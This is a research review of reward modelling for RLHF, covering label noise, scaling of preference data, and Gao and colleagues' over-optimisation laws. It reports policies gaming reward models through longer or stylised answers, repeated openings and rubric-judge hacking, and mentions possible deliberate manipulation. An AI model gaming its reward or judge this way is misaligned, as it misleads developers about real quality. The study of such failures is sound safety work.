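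In the synthetic pairs, a stronger language model wrote the bad answer and a weaker one wrote the good answer. Wang and colleagues gave the weaker model the original prompt and the stronger model a version rewritten to be slightly off topic, so the stronger model's answer was polished but addressed the wrong question. A reward model cannot rank such a pair correctly by fluency alone and has to compare the answers with the prompt. The researchers also tried telling strong models to insert subtle errors into their answers, but that did not work.

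The same project shows that even a vast amount of general preference data may add little once a developer has suitable data of their own. Wang and colleagues started one reward model from WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter model already trained on some 15 million varied preference examples, and another from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model. The model built on WorldPM led early in training but finished slightly behind, scoring 94.1% on RewardBench against 95.2%.

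Nearly all the difference was in chat, especially difficult chat, where WorldPM scored 86.4% and the ordinary model 89.7%. Their safety and reasoning scores were within 0.2 points of each other. The 15 million examples may still help a project with only a few thousand pairs, since WorldPM was ahead when both models had processed little of the new data. The ordinary model had also received instruction training, which alone may have given it an advantage on chat.

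### More prompts or more responses per prompt

A developer can enlarge a dataset by collecting new prompts or by collecting more responses to existing ones. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) compared the two using a set of 11,000 mathematics questions. In one series of experiments, they used all the questions and varied the number of solutions to each, from 5 to 10, 20 and 40. In the other, they used 40 solutions per question and increased the number of questions from an eighth of the set to the whole.

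This design produces datasets of equal size from different numbers of questions. All 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each give 55,000 solutions, as do 1,375 questions with 40 each. To test the reward models, Hou and colleagues had a 9-billion-parameter language model answer MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and had each reward model choose the best of 4 or 64 answers. At equal dataset size, the reward model trained on more questions always did better. The difference was larger with 64 answers, where the reward model has more chances to pick a wrong answer that merely looks right. With 40 solutions per question, performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions.

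Survey statistics can help explain why. Pollsters who interview everyone in a few households learn less than those who interview the same number of people across many households, because members of a household resemble each other. If N observations come in clusters of K, and ρ is the correlation within a cluster, they carry about as much information as N / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a modest correlation of 0.1, chosen for illustration, the 55,000 solutions are equivalent to about 39,000 independent ones in clusters of 5, but only about 11,000 in clusters of 40. The formula strictly applies to estimating an average, so it does not predict a reward model's accuracy.

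The experiment has limited implications for human preferences because its labels recorded whether a solution was correct, which is not a matter of taste. Hou and colleagues also compared datasets with equal numbers of solutions, whereas a project that pays people has to compare equal amounts of labour. A labeller who reads 18 responses can judge one pair for each of nine prompts, which gives at most 9 bits of information, or rank nine responses to each of two prompts, which gives up to 37 bits but covers far fewer topics. Something between these extremes, like the four to nine responses per prompt that OpenAI used across 33,000 prompts, seems a sensible compromise, though none of these studies tested it against the alternatives at equal cost.

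A wide range of prompts has another advantage that appears only during reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made RLHF unstable, and sometimes made it collapse, because the reward model's scores became misleading. They therefore trained the policy only on a subset of the prompts from the preference data. In such a setup, the range of prompts in the preference data also limits what the policy can safely train on.

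### How far labeller disagreement limits accuracy

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, and its reward model agreed with them on 72.4%. More data or more parameters might still have improved the model, because agreement between two people is only a lower bound on the agreement a perfect model could achieve.

Suppose a share m of all labellers prefer the more popular response in a given pair. A perfect reward model always picks that response, so it agrees with a randomly chosen labeller with probability m. Two randomly chosen labellers agree with probability m² + (1 − m)², since they can both side with the majority or both with the minority. This probability is lower than m unless m is 0.5 or 1.

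If all pairs were equally difficult, an agreement rate of 72.6% would imply m = 0.836, and a perfect model would score 83.6%. If labellers were instead unanimous on 45% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, they would still agree 72.6% of the time, but a perfect model would score only 72.6%. For any other mixture, the maximum score lies between these two figures. InstructGPT's reward model may therefore have been at its maximum or 11 points below it.

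The summarisation project suggests which case is more realistic. When OpenAI took the majority verdict of three labellers, agreement with its researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Agreement would not have changed if all the disagreement had come from evenly split pairs, because a majority vote would have been as random as a single vote. If all pairs had been equally difficult, and the researchers had erred as often as the labellers, agreement would have risen to about 78%. So many of the disagreements were probably individual slips, which a reward model can average out by learning from thousands of judgements from labellers. This estimate is loose because the margins of error on the agreement rates are several percentage points.

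Majority voting can also make training labels more accurate, but it uses up labels that could have gone to new pairs. A label's value for learning is roughly proportional to 2A − 1, where A is the rate at which two labellers agree. This approximation assumes that mistakes are independent and equally common on all pairs. At an agreement rate of 72.6%, a single label is worth 0.45 of a perfect one, so three labels on three different pairs are worth 1.36 perfect labels, while three on the same pair, combined by majority vote, are worth only 0.73. OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison. It also found that including low-confidence labels was better than leaving them out, and that removing the work of labellers with poorer agreement rates did not help.

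By the same approximation, each comparison becomes less useful as PPO proceeds. In OpenAI's data, agreement ranged from about 85%, for the best labellers on the easiest comparisons, to about 65%, for the weakest labellers on pairs of summaries from a single PPO-trained policy. Such summaries resemble each other closely. A label is worth 0.70 at 85% agreement and 0.30 at 65%, so a developer who refreshes the reward model with pairs from the latest policy may need more than twice as many labels for the same benefit.

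Shen and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs. The table shows the percentage of its best accuracy that a model kept with 30% of the pairs swapped.

| Reward model built from | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
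| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues call the datasets extremely robust to noise and report that performance holds up until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong, but the table supports a more cautious reading. A model whose best accuracy is 70% would fall to 62% if it kept 88.6% of that accuracy, losing two-fifths of its advantage over guessing, which gives 50%. The 7-billion-parameter base model was affected most on three of the four datasets, possibly because a larger network can memorise more of the wrong labels. The chat version of the same size held up better on all three, so size alone cannot be the reason.

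Swapping labels changes the scores even where the order of the responses stays the same. Shen and colleagues found that as they swapped more labels, the predicted probabilities gathered around 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if 95% of labellers would choose response A over response B, the score gap is 2.9. If 30% of labels are then swapped at random, A wins only 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 5% = 68% of the time, and the gap that fits the data shrinks to 0.75. The reward model still orders the pair correctly, so its accuracy doesn't change.

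PPO, however, balances score gaps against the KL penalty. If noisy labels shrink every gap to about a quarter of its size and β stays the same, the penalty becomes about four times as large relative to the gaps, and the policy stays closer to its starting point. The developer can lower β to compensate. GRPO commonly divides the scores by their spread within each group of responses, which restores the gaps automatically but also magnifies any random error in the scores.

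## How over-optimisation varies with reward model size

Gao and colleagues used a gold model to measure how long a reward model stays useful once PPO starts to change the policy, which accuracy on a fixed test set does not show. With a larger reward model, the policy could move further before its responses got worse, and it improved more before that point. Two formulas describe the results, one for PPO and one for best-of-n.

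### The gold-model experiment

The setup follows InstructGPT's. The policy and reward models start from pretrained GPT-3 models, and the prompts are a similarly broad mix of instructions. The gold model is InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model.

The policy generated the responses in all 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained each proxy on 90,000 pairs and used the other 10,000 to measure validation loss. Two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters did little better than guessing and did not fit the trend, so the researchers left them out.

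They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO in one set of experiments and best-of-n in another. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, so only PPO's limit on each update slowed the policy's change.

To make the scores comparable, Gao and colleagues shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one. A gold reward of 1.8 therefore means the average response has improved by about 1.8 standard deviations.

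In one of their examples of optimisation against a weak proxy, a 12-million-parameter reward model picks the best of n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, it picks the correct answer, "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picks a muddled sentence about tornadoes, which has a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picks an answer about potholes damaging vehicles, which has a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer.

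So the gold model makes mistakes too, and its mistaken scores count as quality in the experiment. On this prompt, the gold score also rises and falls several times as n grows. The curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

### The laws for PPO and best-of-n

Both formulas use the square root of the KL distance, d = √KL. For small changes to a policy, the KL distance grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. In PPO runs without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.

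For PPO, the gold reward R follows

R = d(α − β ln d)

and for best-of-n it follows

R = d(α − βd)

The coefficients α and β come from fitting the curves, and each method has its own values. The term αd is a gain that grows in proportion to d. The term with β is a loss that grows faster than d and eventually outweighs the gain.

The peak lies where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d* = α/(2β). Putting this back into the formula gives a peak reward of R* = α²/(4β). (A chart caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

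For PPO, the slope is α − β − β ln d. It reaches zero when ln d = α/β − 1, so

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

At that point, the bracket in the PPO formula equals α − β(α/β − 1) = β, so the peak reward is R* = βd*.

The formulas also show how quickly the gain disappears after the gold reward peaks. Under PPO, the gold reward returns to its starting level when d is 2.7 times its value at the peak, or 7.4 times in terms of KL distance. Under best-of-n, this happens at twice the value of d at the peak, or four times the KL distance.

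The best-of-n formula has passed a more demanding test than the PPO formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, a KL distance of 5.9 nats, and then found that it still fit the results up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. They chose the PPO formula after seeing all the curves. When they fitted its coefficients to the early part of each run, it also predicted the later part well, but they had already seen the later part when they chose the formula.

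### What a larger reward model changes

Under PPO, a single value of α fits reward models of every size, while β falls smoothly as the reward model grows, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. Under best-of-n, both coefficients change smoothly with size.

This table shows the effect of a lower β, using illustrative values that do not come from the paper. They assume PPO with α = 1, a smaller reward model with β = 0.4 and a larger one with β = 0.3.

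| KL distance | Gold reward, β = 0.4 | Gold reward, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 nats | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| 20 nats | 1.79 (peak) | 2.46 |
| 106 nats | 0.69 | 3.09 (peak) |
| 148 nats | 0.0 | 3.05 |

Lowering β by a quarter moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 nats to 106 nats and raises the peak reward from 1.8 to 3.1. Because d, the square root of the KL divergence, is roughly proportional to training time, the larger reward model's peak comes after about 2.3 times as many steps, even though the KL divergence there is about five times as large.

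At 4 nats, the two rewards differ by only 0.13. Using a small reward model therefore does little harm if the developer stops training early, but a lot if training is long. A short comparison can also fail to show the difference. OpenAI's early finding that its 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies would fit runs that stopped well before the smaller model's peak, although Gao and colleagues tested no proxy above 3 billion parameters.

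Changing β has a milder effect on the best-of-n formula. With α held at 1 for simplicity, lowering β from 0.20 to 0.15 moves the peak from 6.3 to 11.1 nats and raises the peak reward from 1.25 to 1.67. But reaching the second peak takes about 180,000 samples per prompt instead of 1,400. A developer would usually run out of compute first, so the lower β would mainly raise the reward at the values of n their compute allows.

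The PPO peak is hard to predict accurately because β is in the denominator of an exponent. If the larger reward model's true β were 0.27 instead of 0.30, an error of 10%, its peak would be at 223 nats instead of 106. A developer who fitted β on a few small reward models and extrapolated to a large one could easily get β wrong by 10%.

The trend in β cannot continue indefinitely either. If β falls by a fixed amount with every doubling of reward model size, it eventually reaches zero, and under the formula the gold reward would then rise forever. The predictions become implausible well before that. At β = 0.2, the peak would be at about 3,000 nats, with responses 10.9 standard deviations better than at the start. The law describes how over-optimisation changed between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and gives no good reason to expect a big enough reward model to be immune to it.

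The formulas also do not give a direct comparison between PPO and best-of-n. PPO moves much further in KL distance for the same improvement, because every update starts from an already changed policy, while best-of-n only selects among the starting policy's responses. Some of PPO's changes may also raise the KL distance without affecting either reward. A KL distance that is safe for best-of-n is therefore not a useful limit for PPO. The methods look more alike on a plot of gold reward against proxy reward, where PPO starts with a wider gap between the two rewards but eventually reaches a higher gold reward.

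### Why noise alone does not explain the fall

The simplest explanation of over-optimisation is random error. Suppose the proxy score of a response is its true quality X plus an independent error Z. A response with a very high score is then likely to be good, but also likely to have had a lucky error. If both X and Z are normally distributed, the expected share of the gain in proxy score that is real equals

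Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. With a variance of 1 for quality and 0.5 for the error, the share is 1/1.5, or two-thirds. A response that scores 3 points above average is on average 2 points better, and one that scores 6 points above average is 4 points better.

This return is disappointing, but selecting for a higher proxy score always selects for higher quality too, because the share is the same at every score and always above zero. Gao and colleagues also proved that the formula holds approximately for errors confined to a narrow range. Since their gold reward rose and then fell, the proxies' errors must have been of another kind. Gao and colleagues link the noise to α because proxy scores rise roughly in line with d, and α is lower than that slope by the amount lost to noise.

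A constant error does even less harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that adds the same number to every score still ranks all responses correctly, so best-of-n picks the same winners. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the responses that optimisation selects for.

Independent errors can cause quality to fall if they are rare and large. For example, suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 responses perfectly but gives the remaining one 10 extra points regardless of its quality. We can then calculate the average quality of the highest-scoring response.

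| n | Chance that the sample contains a faulty score | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.5 |

The quality first rises because the reward model is nearly always right. It falls once the sample usually contains a response with a faulty score that outscores all the others. It rises again at n = 10,000 because the sample contains about ten such responses and the reward model correctly picks the best of them. Real curves can also vary in shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which the true reward may improve steadily, peak and fall, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

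*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. When the sum of a response's quality and a heavy-tailed error is very large, the error usually accounts for almost all of it, so the top-scoring responses can be no better than average. However, the gold reward falls without limit in both of Gao and colleagues' formulas, and an independent error cannot explain why quality would drop far below its starting level.

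Their own explanation is that the errors depend on the response. As the policy's text departs from the reward model's training data, patterns that held in that data, such as longer answers being better, stop holding, but the reward model still rewards them. They attribute most of β to such failures and take its decline with size as a sign that larger reward models generalise better to unfamiliar text. This fits the finding that α does not change under PPO, since early in a run the policy's responses still resemble the training data. The researchers did not test the explanation by examining which responses the proxies overrated.

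A more recent theory supports separating the steady rise from the fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* treats responses as random draws whose gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It proves that a policy at a KL distance of K cannot gain more than σ√(2K) on average, or 1.41σd. The gain is limited for the same reason as in best-of-n, where the best of many normal draws improves only slowly as the number of draws increases. At 20 nats, the ceiling is 6.3 standard deviations, well above the 1.8 in the illustrative example.

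The theory also puts a second ceiling on the policy's gain, σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. This ceiling applies however far the policy moves, because the comparisons contain limited information about which responses are good. It rises very slowly with data. Increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the useful KL distance by about 6 nats. In the paper's experiments, the peak gold reward closely followed the predicted curve for all three proxy sizes, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels.

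However, neither ceiling ever falls. The paper's proofs use an ideal proxy that gives each response its expected gold reward given the comparisons. For such a proxy, the average proxy reward equals the average gold reward, so further optimisation could never lower the gold reward, and too little data would only make it plateau. The gold reward can fall only if the reward model scores some responses higher than its data justify, and the theory doesn't cover how often small networks do this compared with large ones. It therefore explains why the gain follows √KL, but not why β depends on reward model size.

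### What happens when the policy grows instead

If larger policies exploit a reward model's errors more effectively, developers would have to enlarge the reward model whenever they enlarge the policy. Gao and colleagues tested whether larger policies do this by comparing policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both optimised against a 12-million-parameter reward model. They saw similar results when they repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

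The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better responses than the smaller one, gained less from optimisation and covered less KL distance in the same number of PPO steps. But the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance, even though it was 500 times the size of the 12-million-parameter reward model and the smaller policy was only 100 times. In these experiments, the reward model's own size mattered much more than its size relative to the policy.

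The researchers had expected the larger policy to peak sooner. They suggest that a larger policy may just model the human-written demonstrations more accurately, and that reinforcement learning adjusts this starting point in much the same way at either size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the result rests on only two policy sizes.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found similar results in a quite different setting. It used GRPO to train policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. All three policies reached similar rewards from this weak judge. A panel of reference judges gave the larger policies higher scores, but the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate at every size.

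*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to answer safety questions about images. Larger policies over-optimised less, but they still exploited the reward. Under the weaker of two reward designs, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, gave worse answers than the supervised starting model in 54.9% of comparisons. The better design reduced this to 26.4%.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* also cites an experiment in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter model. Both were trained by direct alignment, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy's own probabilities act as the reward model, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model. The result could reflect a better implicit reward model, and it is little evidence about a large policy paired with a small reward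 model. The same review cites a study of other reinforcement learning tasks that found the opposite, with more capable agents often reaching higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the largest policy peaked early under a judge that reasoned first, which also conflicts with Gao and colleagues' result. Their larger policy moved more slowly and peaked at almost the same distance, so it would have needed more training steps to peak. The later experiment used online DPO and creative writing, either of which could explain the difference.

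Its results on judge size agree better with the idea that a reward model's own size matters. With judges that gave a verdict without reasoning, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak Elo rating of 1,488 when the judge had 4 billion parameters, 1,549 when it had 8 billion and 1,719 when it had 14 billion. These ratings are calculated from a gold model's pairwise verdicts, as a chess player's rating is from game results. On the usual Elo scale, the policy trained with the 14-billion judge would win about 79% of comparisons against the one trained with the 4-billion judge. Making the judge larger than the policy therefore still brought a substantial gain. The trend is not entirely regular, since among judges that reasoned first, the 8-billion model did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

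These experiments do not support a fixed ratio between policy size and reward model size. If a developer enlarges the policy, the existing reward model may or may not fail sooner.

### Where the laws may not hold

The PPO formula is wrong near the starting point. As d approaches zero, ln d goes to negative infinity and the slope becomes infinite, which would mean that the first tiny change to the policy improves the gold reward at an unlimited rate. At 1 nat, ln d is zero, so the gold reward equals α for every reward model size. Below 1 nat, a higher β gives a higher reward, so a 3-million-parameter reward model would oddly appear better than a 3-billion-parameter one.

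Gao and colleagues tried to remove the steep slope at zero. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) makes that slope equal to α, but the formula then predicted the later part of the runs much less well. They also tried d(α − βd^γ), which has an extra coefficient γ and is the best-of-n formula when γ = 1. For PPO, the best fits had γ close to zero, where d^γ is nearly 1 + γ ln d and the formula turns into the logarithmic one. They therefore kept the simpler logarithmic version. It summarises the curves over the range that matters in practice, but they did not derive it from a theory of how PPO works.

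The formula's flexibility is another reason to be cautious about a good fit. *RePO* (2025) applied the same type of formula to a direct alignment method, but replaced KL distance with the average margin between the preferred and rejected responses, and gold reward with the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. The formula again fit well. This could mean that over-optimisation follows a common pattern across methods, or just that a formula with two adjustable coefficients can match most curves that rise and then fall.

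Unlike human preference data, these labels contain no noise. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the experiment with openly available models and reversed 25% of the labels in one version. It used a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion, and a gold model of 7 billion that other researchers had trained on human preferences. Over-optimisation appeared with both kinds of labels, and larger proxies again led to higher gold rewards. The general pattern therefore does not depend on OpenAI's models or on perfect labels, but three sizes are too few to establish whether β falls at the same rate with noisy labels.

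That experiment also shows how training settings can affect a comparison of sizes. Coste and colleagues gave most PPO runs 3,000 steps but gave 6,000 to those with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, because the policy improved more slowly with them. At 3,000 steps, a large reward model might look worse than it is because the policy has not reached its peak. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing whole curves, but they mostly used default PPO settings and warn that other settings could give different trends.

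The gold model is a more serious limitation because it has 6 billion parameters, only twice as many as the largest proxy, and comes from the same GPT-3 family. The researchers acknowledge that reward models may resemble each other more than they resemble people. If larger proxies also resemble the gold model more closely, part of the fall in β reflects that resemblance and not more accurate scoring of quality. The advantage of size might then be smaller when humans judge the outputs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reduces this risk by taking its 70-billion-parameter gold model and its proxies from different families, but it used only best-of-n and a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning. It did not train any policies with PPO, and it lists human preferences and policy training as the next things to test.

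Another open question is what happens when developers retrain the reward model during RLHF. Gao and colleagues extended their PPO formula to this case by assuming that α and β stay the same and that k rounds each cover a distance of d/k. Adding up the rounds gives

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The peak reward and the d at which it occurs then both become k times as large. In the illustrative example, four rounds with the smaller reward model would raise the peak reward from 1.8 to 7.2. The researchers cautioned that this might hold only up to some number of rounds.

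Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of PPO with a policy of 410 million parameters, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model that labelled fresh responses in every round. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round as the reward models became more reliable, but a small amount remained after the fourth. For most methods, the gains diminished after the third round, whereas the formula predicts the same gain from every round. More reliable reward models should have made the later rounds better than the formula predicts, so the formula probably omits some limit on how much a policy can improve. Retraining can therefore make up for some of a small reward model's weakness, but its benefit does not keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

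The laws describe policies that find high-scoring errors by chance. Gao and colleagues did not think their models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they warn that the trends could stop holding once policies can. A capable policy might find a serious flaw after changing its behaviour very little, and a large reward model or a small KL distance would then offer less protection than these curves suggest.

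## Training runs that compared small and large reward models

Gao and colleagues measured quality with a gold model, but a developer choosing a reward model also wants to know how the trained policy does on ordinary tests of mathematics, coding and chat. OpenAI gave no such scores for its early comparison of reward model sizes. Ivison, Wang and colleagues believed they were the first to publish such scores for reward models of different sizes, in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024).

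### Two comparisons under PPO

Ivison and colleagues used PPO to train Tülu 2 13B, an open chat model based on Llama 2. Their 13- and 70-billion-parameter reward models started from Tülu 2 models and were trained on the same 60,908 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. The PPO prompts also came from UltraFeedback. The researchers then ran 11 benchmarks in six categories (factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following) and averaged the category scores.

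The average was 56.8 before PPO, 62.2 after PPO with the 13-billion-parameter reward model and 62.8 with the 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model therefore produced 90% of the larger one's improvement (5.4 of 6.0 points). The paper recommends a large reward model for the best results but notes that the smaller one does almost as well when compute is limited.

Most of the remaining 0.6 points came from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, where the policy scored 46 before PPO, 53 with the smaller reward model and 58 with the larger one. GSM8K makes up half of one category, so five points there add about 0.4 to the overall average. With the larger reward model, instruction following was 1.4 points higher and truthfulness 0.8 higher, while coding and factual knowledge were slightly lower.

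The larger reward model's advantage was much smaller after PPO than in tests of the reward models on their own. In those tests, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 61.0% on RewardBench and the 70-billion-parameter model 73.6%. When each model picked the best of 16 answers from the starting policy, the average score on benchmarks with long answers rose by 5.8 points with the smaller model and 10.3 points with the larger.

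The result was similar with a newer policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with an average score of 61.3. PPO raised the average to 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and to 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. Compared with the smaller reward model, the larger one improved reasoning and truthfulness by more than three points each and lowered knowledge and coding by about one point each.

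In 2024, Hou and colleagues compared reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters by using each to train a 9-billion-parameter policy from the GLM4 family with PPO. They trained the reward models on preference pairs for chat, which made up about 40% of the data, and on labels marking mathematics and code solutions as right or wrong. This table gives the results of training with four responses per prompt.

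| Benchmark | Before PPO | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 48.2 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 21.0 | 24.0 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.3 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.4 | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| Average | 50.7 | 52.3 | 53.5 |

In Hou and colleagues' experiment, the smaller reward model brought 57% of the improvement, compared with 90% in Ivison and colleagues'. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference. Ivison and colleagues' average includes truthfulness and instruction following, which rose by 10 to 16 points with either reward model. On GSM8K alone, their smaller reward model brought 7 of the 12 points, or 58%, close to the share in Hou and colleagues' average. Both experiments suggest that a small reward model provides most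 of PPO's improvement in chat but a much smaller share of its improvement in reasoning.

A developer can also try to improve results with a small reward model by sampling more responses per prompt. With 16 responses, Hou and colleagues' averages were 53.0 for the 9-billion-parameter reward model and 53.6 for the 32-billion one, so the gap halved. The smaller model's average was still slightly below the 53.5 that the larger one achieved with four responses.

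Quadrupling the number of responses instead of using a larger reward model takes more compute. Generating, scoring and learning from four times as many responses of the same length takes about four times the compute. By the usual operation counts, moving from a 9-billion-parameter to a 32-billion-parameter reward model raises the compute per token by 26% if the value model stays at 9 billion parameters, and by 128% if the value model grows as well.

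### How data and prompts change the advantage

The larger reward model's advantage on GSM8K depended on the training data. Ivison and colleagues trained a second pair of reward models, again with 13 and 70 billion parameters, on a mixture of six datasets that included UltraFeedback and a set of mathematics solutions. The policy then scored 51.0 on GSM8K with the smaller model and 51.5 with the larger, so nearly all of the advantage was gone.

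The benefit of a larger reward model moved from mathematics to chat when the mixed data replaced UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the policy's answers to those of a fixed competitor. With the UltraFeedback reward models, the policy won 26.1% of these comparisons after training with the smaller one and 26.7% after training with the larger. With the mixed-data reward models, it won 25.7% and 31.6%, respectively. The policy, the prompts and the two reward model sizes stayed the same.

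The overall averages for the mixed-data pair were 61.6 and 61.8, so the 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback (62.2) beat a 70-billion-parameter one trained on more varied data. Ivison and colleagues suspect that noisy examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange caused the larger model's disappointing RewardBench score. A 70-billion-parameter model has more capacity to fit that noise. They didn't test this by removing the Stack Exchange data.

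The choice of prompts for PPO also affected the results. With prompts from GSM8K's own training set, both 70-billion-parameter reward models led to large improvements on its test questions, from 46% to 62% in the best run. The 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model gave worse results with any mathematics prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts. A larger reward model therefore seems to work better with prompts outside its training data, which would help a developer improve a policy in one subject without collecting new preferences for it.

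Replacing some of the UltraFeedback prompts with mathematics and coding prompts slightly lowered the average score of the 13-billion policy, whichever reward model it trained with. With the Llama 3 policy and the 70-billion reward model, the same change lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9, well below the 61.3 scored before PPO, and lowered the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. The 6.9-point drop in the average was almost eight times the 0.9-point gain from choosing the larger reward model.

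### Length and style under a small reward model

A policy can learn to raise its reward score by writing long or heavily formatted answers, and an average over benchmarks can hide this. Wang and colleagues looked for this problem in their work on Nemotron-Cascade. They trained reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on the same preference data, starting from Qwen2.5 instruction-following models. They then used each one to train AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with the same GRPO recipe.

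On RewardBench, the four reward models scored 91.98%, 93.22%, 93.56% and 95.15%, from smallest to largest. All four scores are high, but the largest model's average error rate was 40% lower than the smallest's. Going from 14 to 32 billion parameters added only 0.3 points, while going from 32 to 72 billion added 1.6.

The trained policies differed more clearly on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares a policy's answers to difficult user requests with those of a baseline model. Such judges tend to favour certain styles, so Wang and colleagues also reported scores with style control, a statistical correction that estimates and removes the effect of features such as length and formatting on the score.

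With style control applied to Arena-Hard, the policy trained against the 72-billion-parameter reward model scored highest, while the policy trained against the 7-billion-parameter model lost a substantial part of its score. The training curves suggest that the smaller reward model gave higher rewards to longer responses and that the policy learned to produce them. Its responses grew longer as the reward rose, whereas response length stayed much more stable under the larger reward model.

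Another set of runs with the 7-billion-parameter reward model shows the size of the effect. In the first version, the best checkpoint came after 550 training steps and scored 48.7 on Arena-Hard, or 46.6 with style control. The second version added a technique to stabilise training, lasted until step 950 and scored 50.8, or 45.8 with style control. A developer who looked only at the ordinary score would have preferred the longer run, which scored 2.1 points higher, even though it scored 0.8 points lower with style control.

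Two runs with the 72-billion-parameter reward model show smaller gaps, of 0.9 and 1.7 points. They used a different policy, with 8 billion parameters, which scored around 90 on Arena-Hard. Scores that close to the maximum leave less room for a gap, so these runs are only weak evidence that the larger reward model was harder to exploit through style.

A reward model that can't tell which of two arguments is sound can still lower its training loss by relying on length and formatting. Similarly, one that lacks a relevant fact can learn to prefer a confident tone. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this reliance on style while developing their reward models, where the smaller ones gave more weight to style and less to overall quality. They did not isolate the cause.

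Policies can also get high scores from a judge without writing longer answers. In the creative-writing experiments of *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a judge of the same size produced stories that the 32-billion-parameter gold judge rated highly. At the policy's peak, 94% of its stories began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories for one prompt cannot detect repetition across the policy's output, and making the judge larger would not by itself fix this.

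In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the policy trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model scored about 3 percentage points higher on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, than the policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter model. Their scores on programming benchmarks differed by less than 1 point. The RLHF recipe excludes prompts about mathematics and competitive programming, so the larger model's advantage on AIME probably did not come from judging mathematics better. Wang and colleagues found that RLHF generally helps reasoning by reducing repetition and padding, and a reward model that encourages length would counteract that benefit.

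### Reward models larger than the policy

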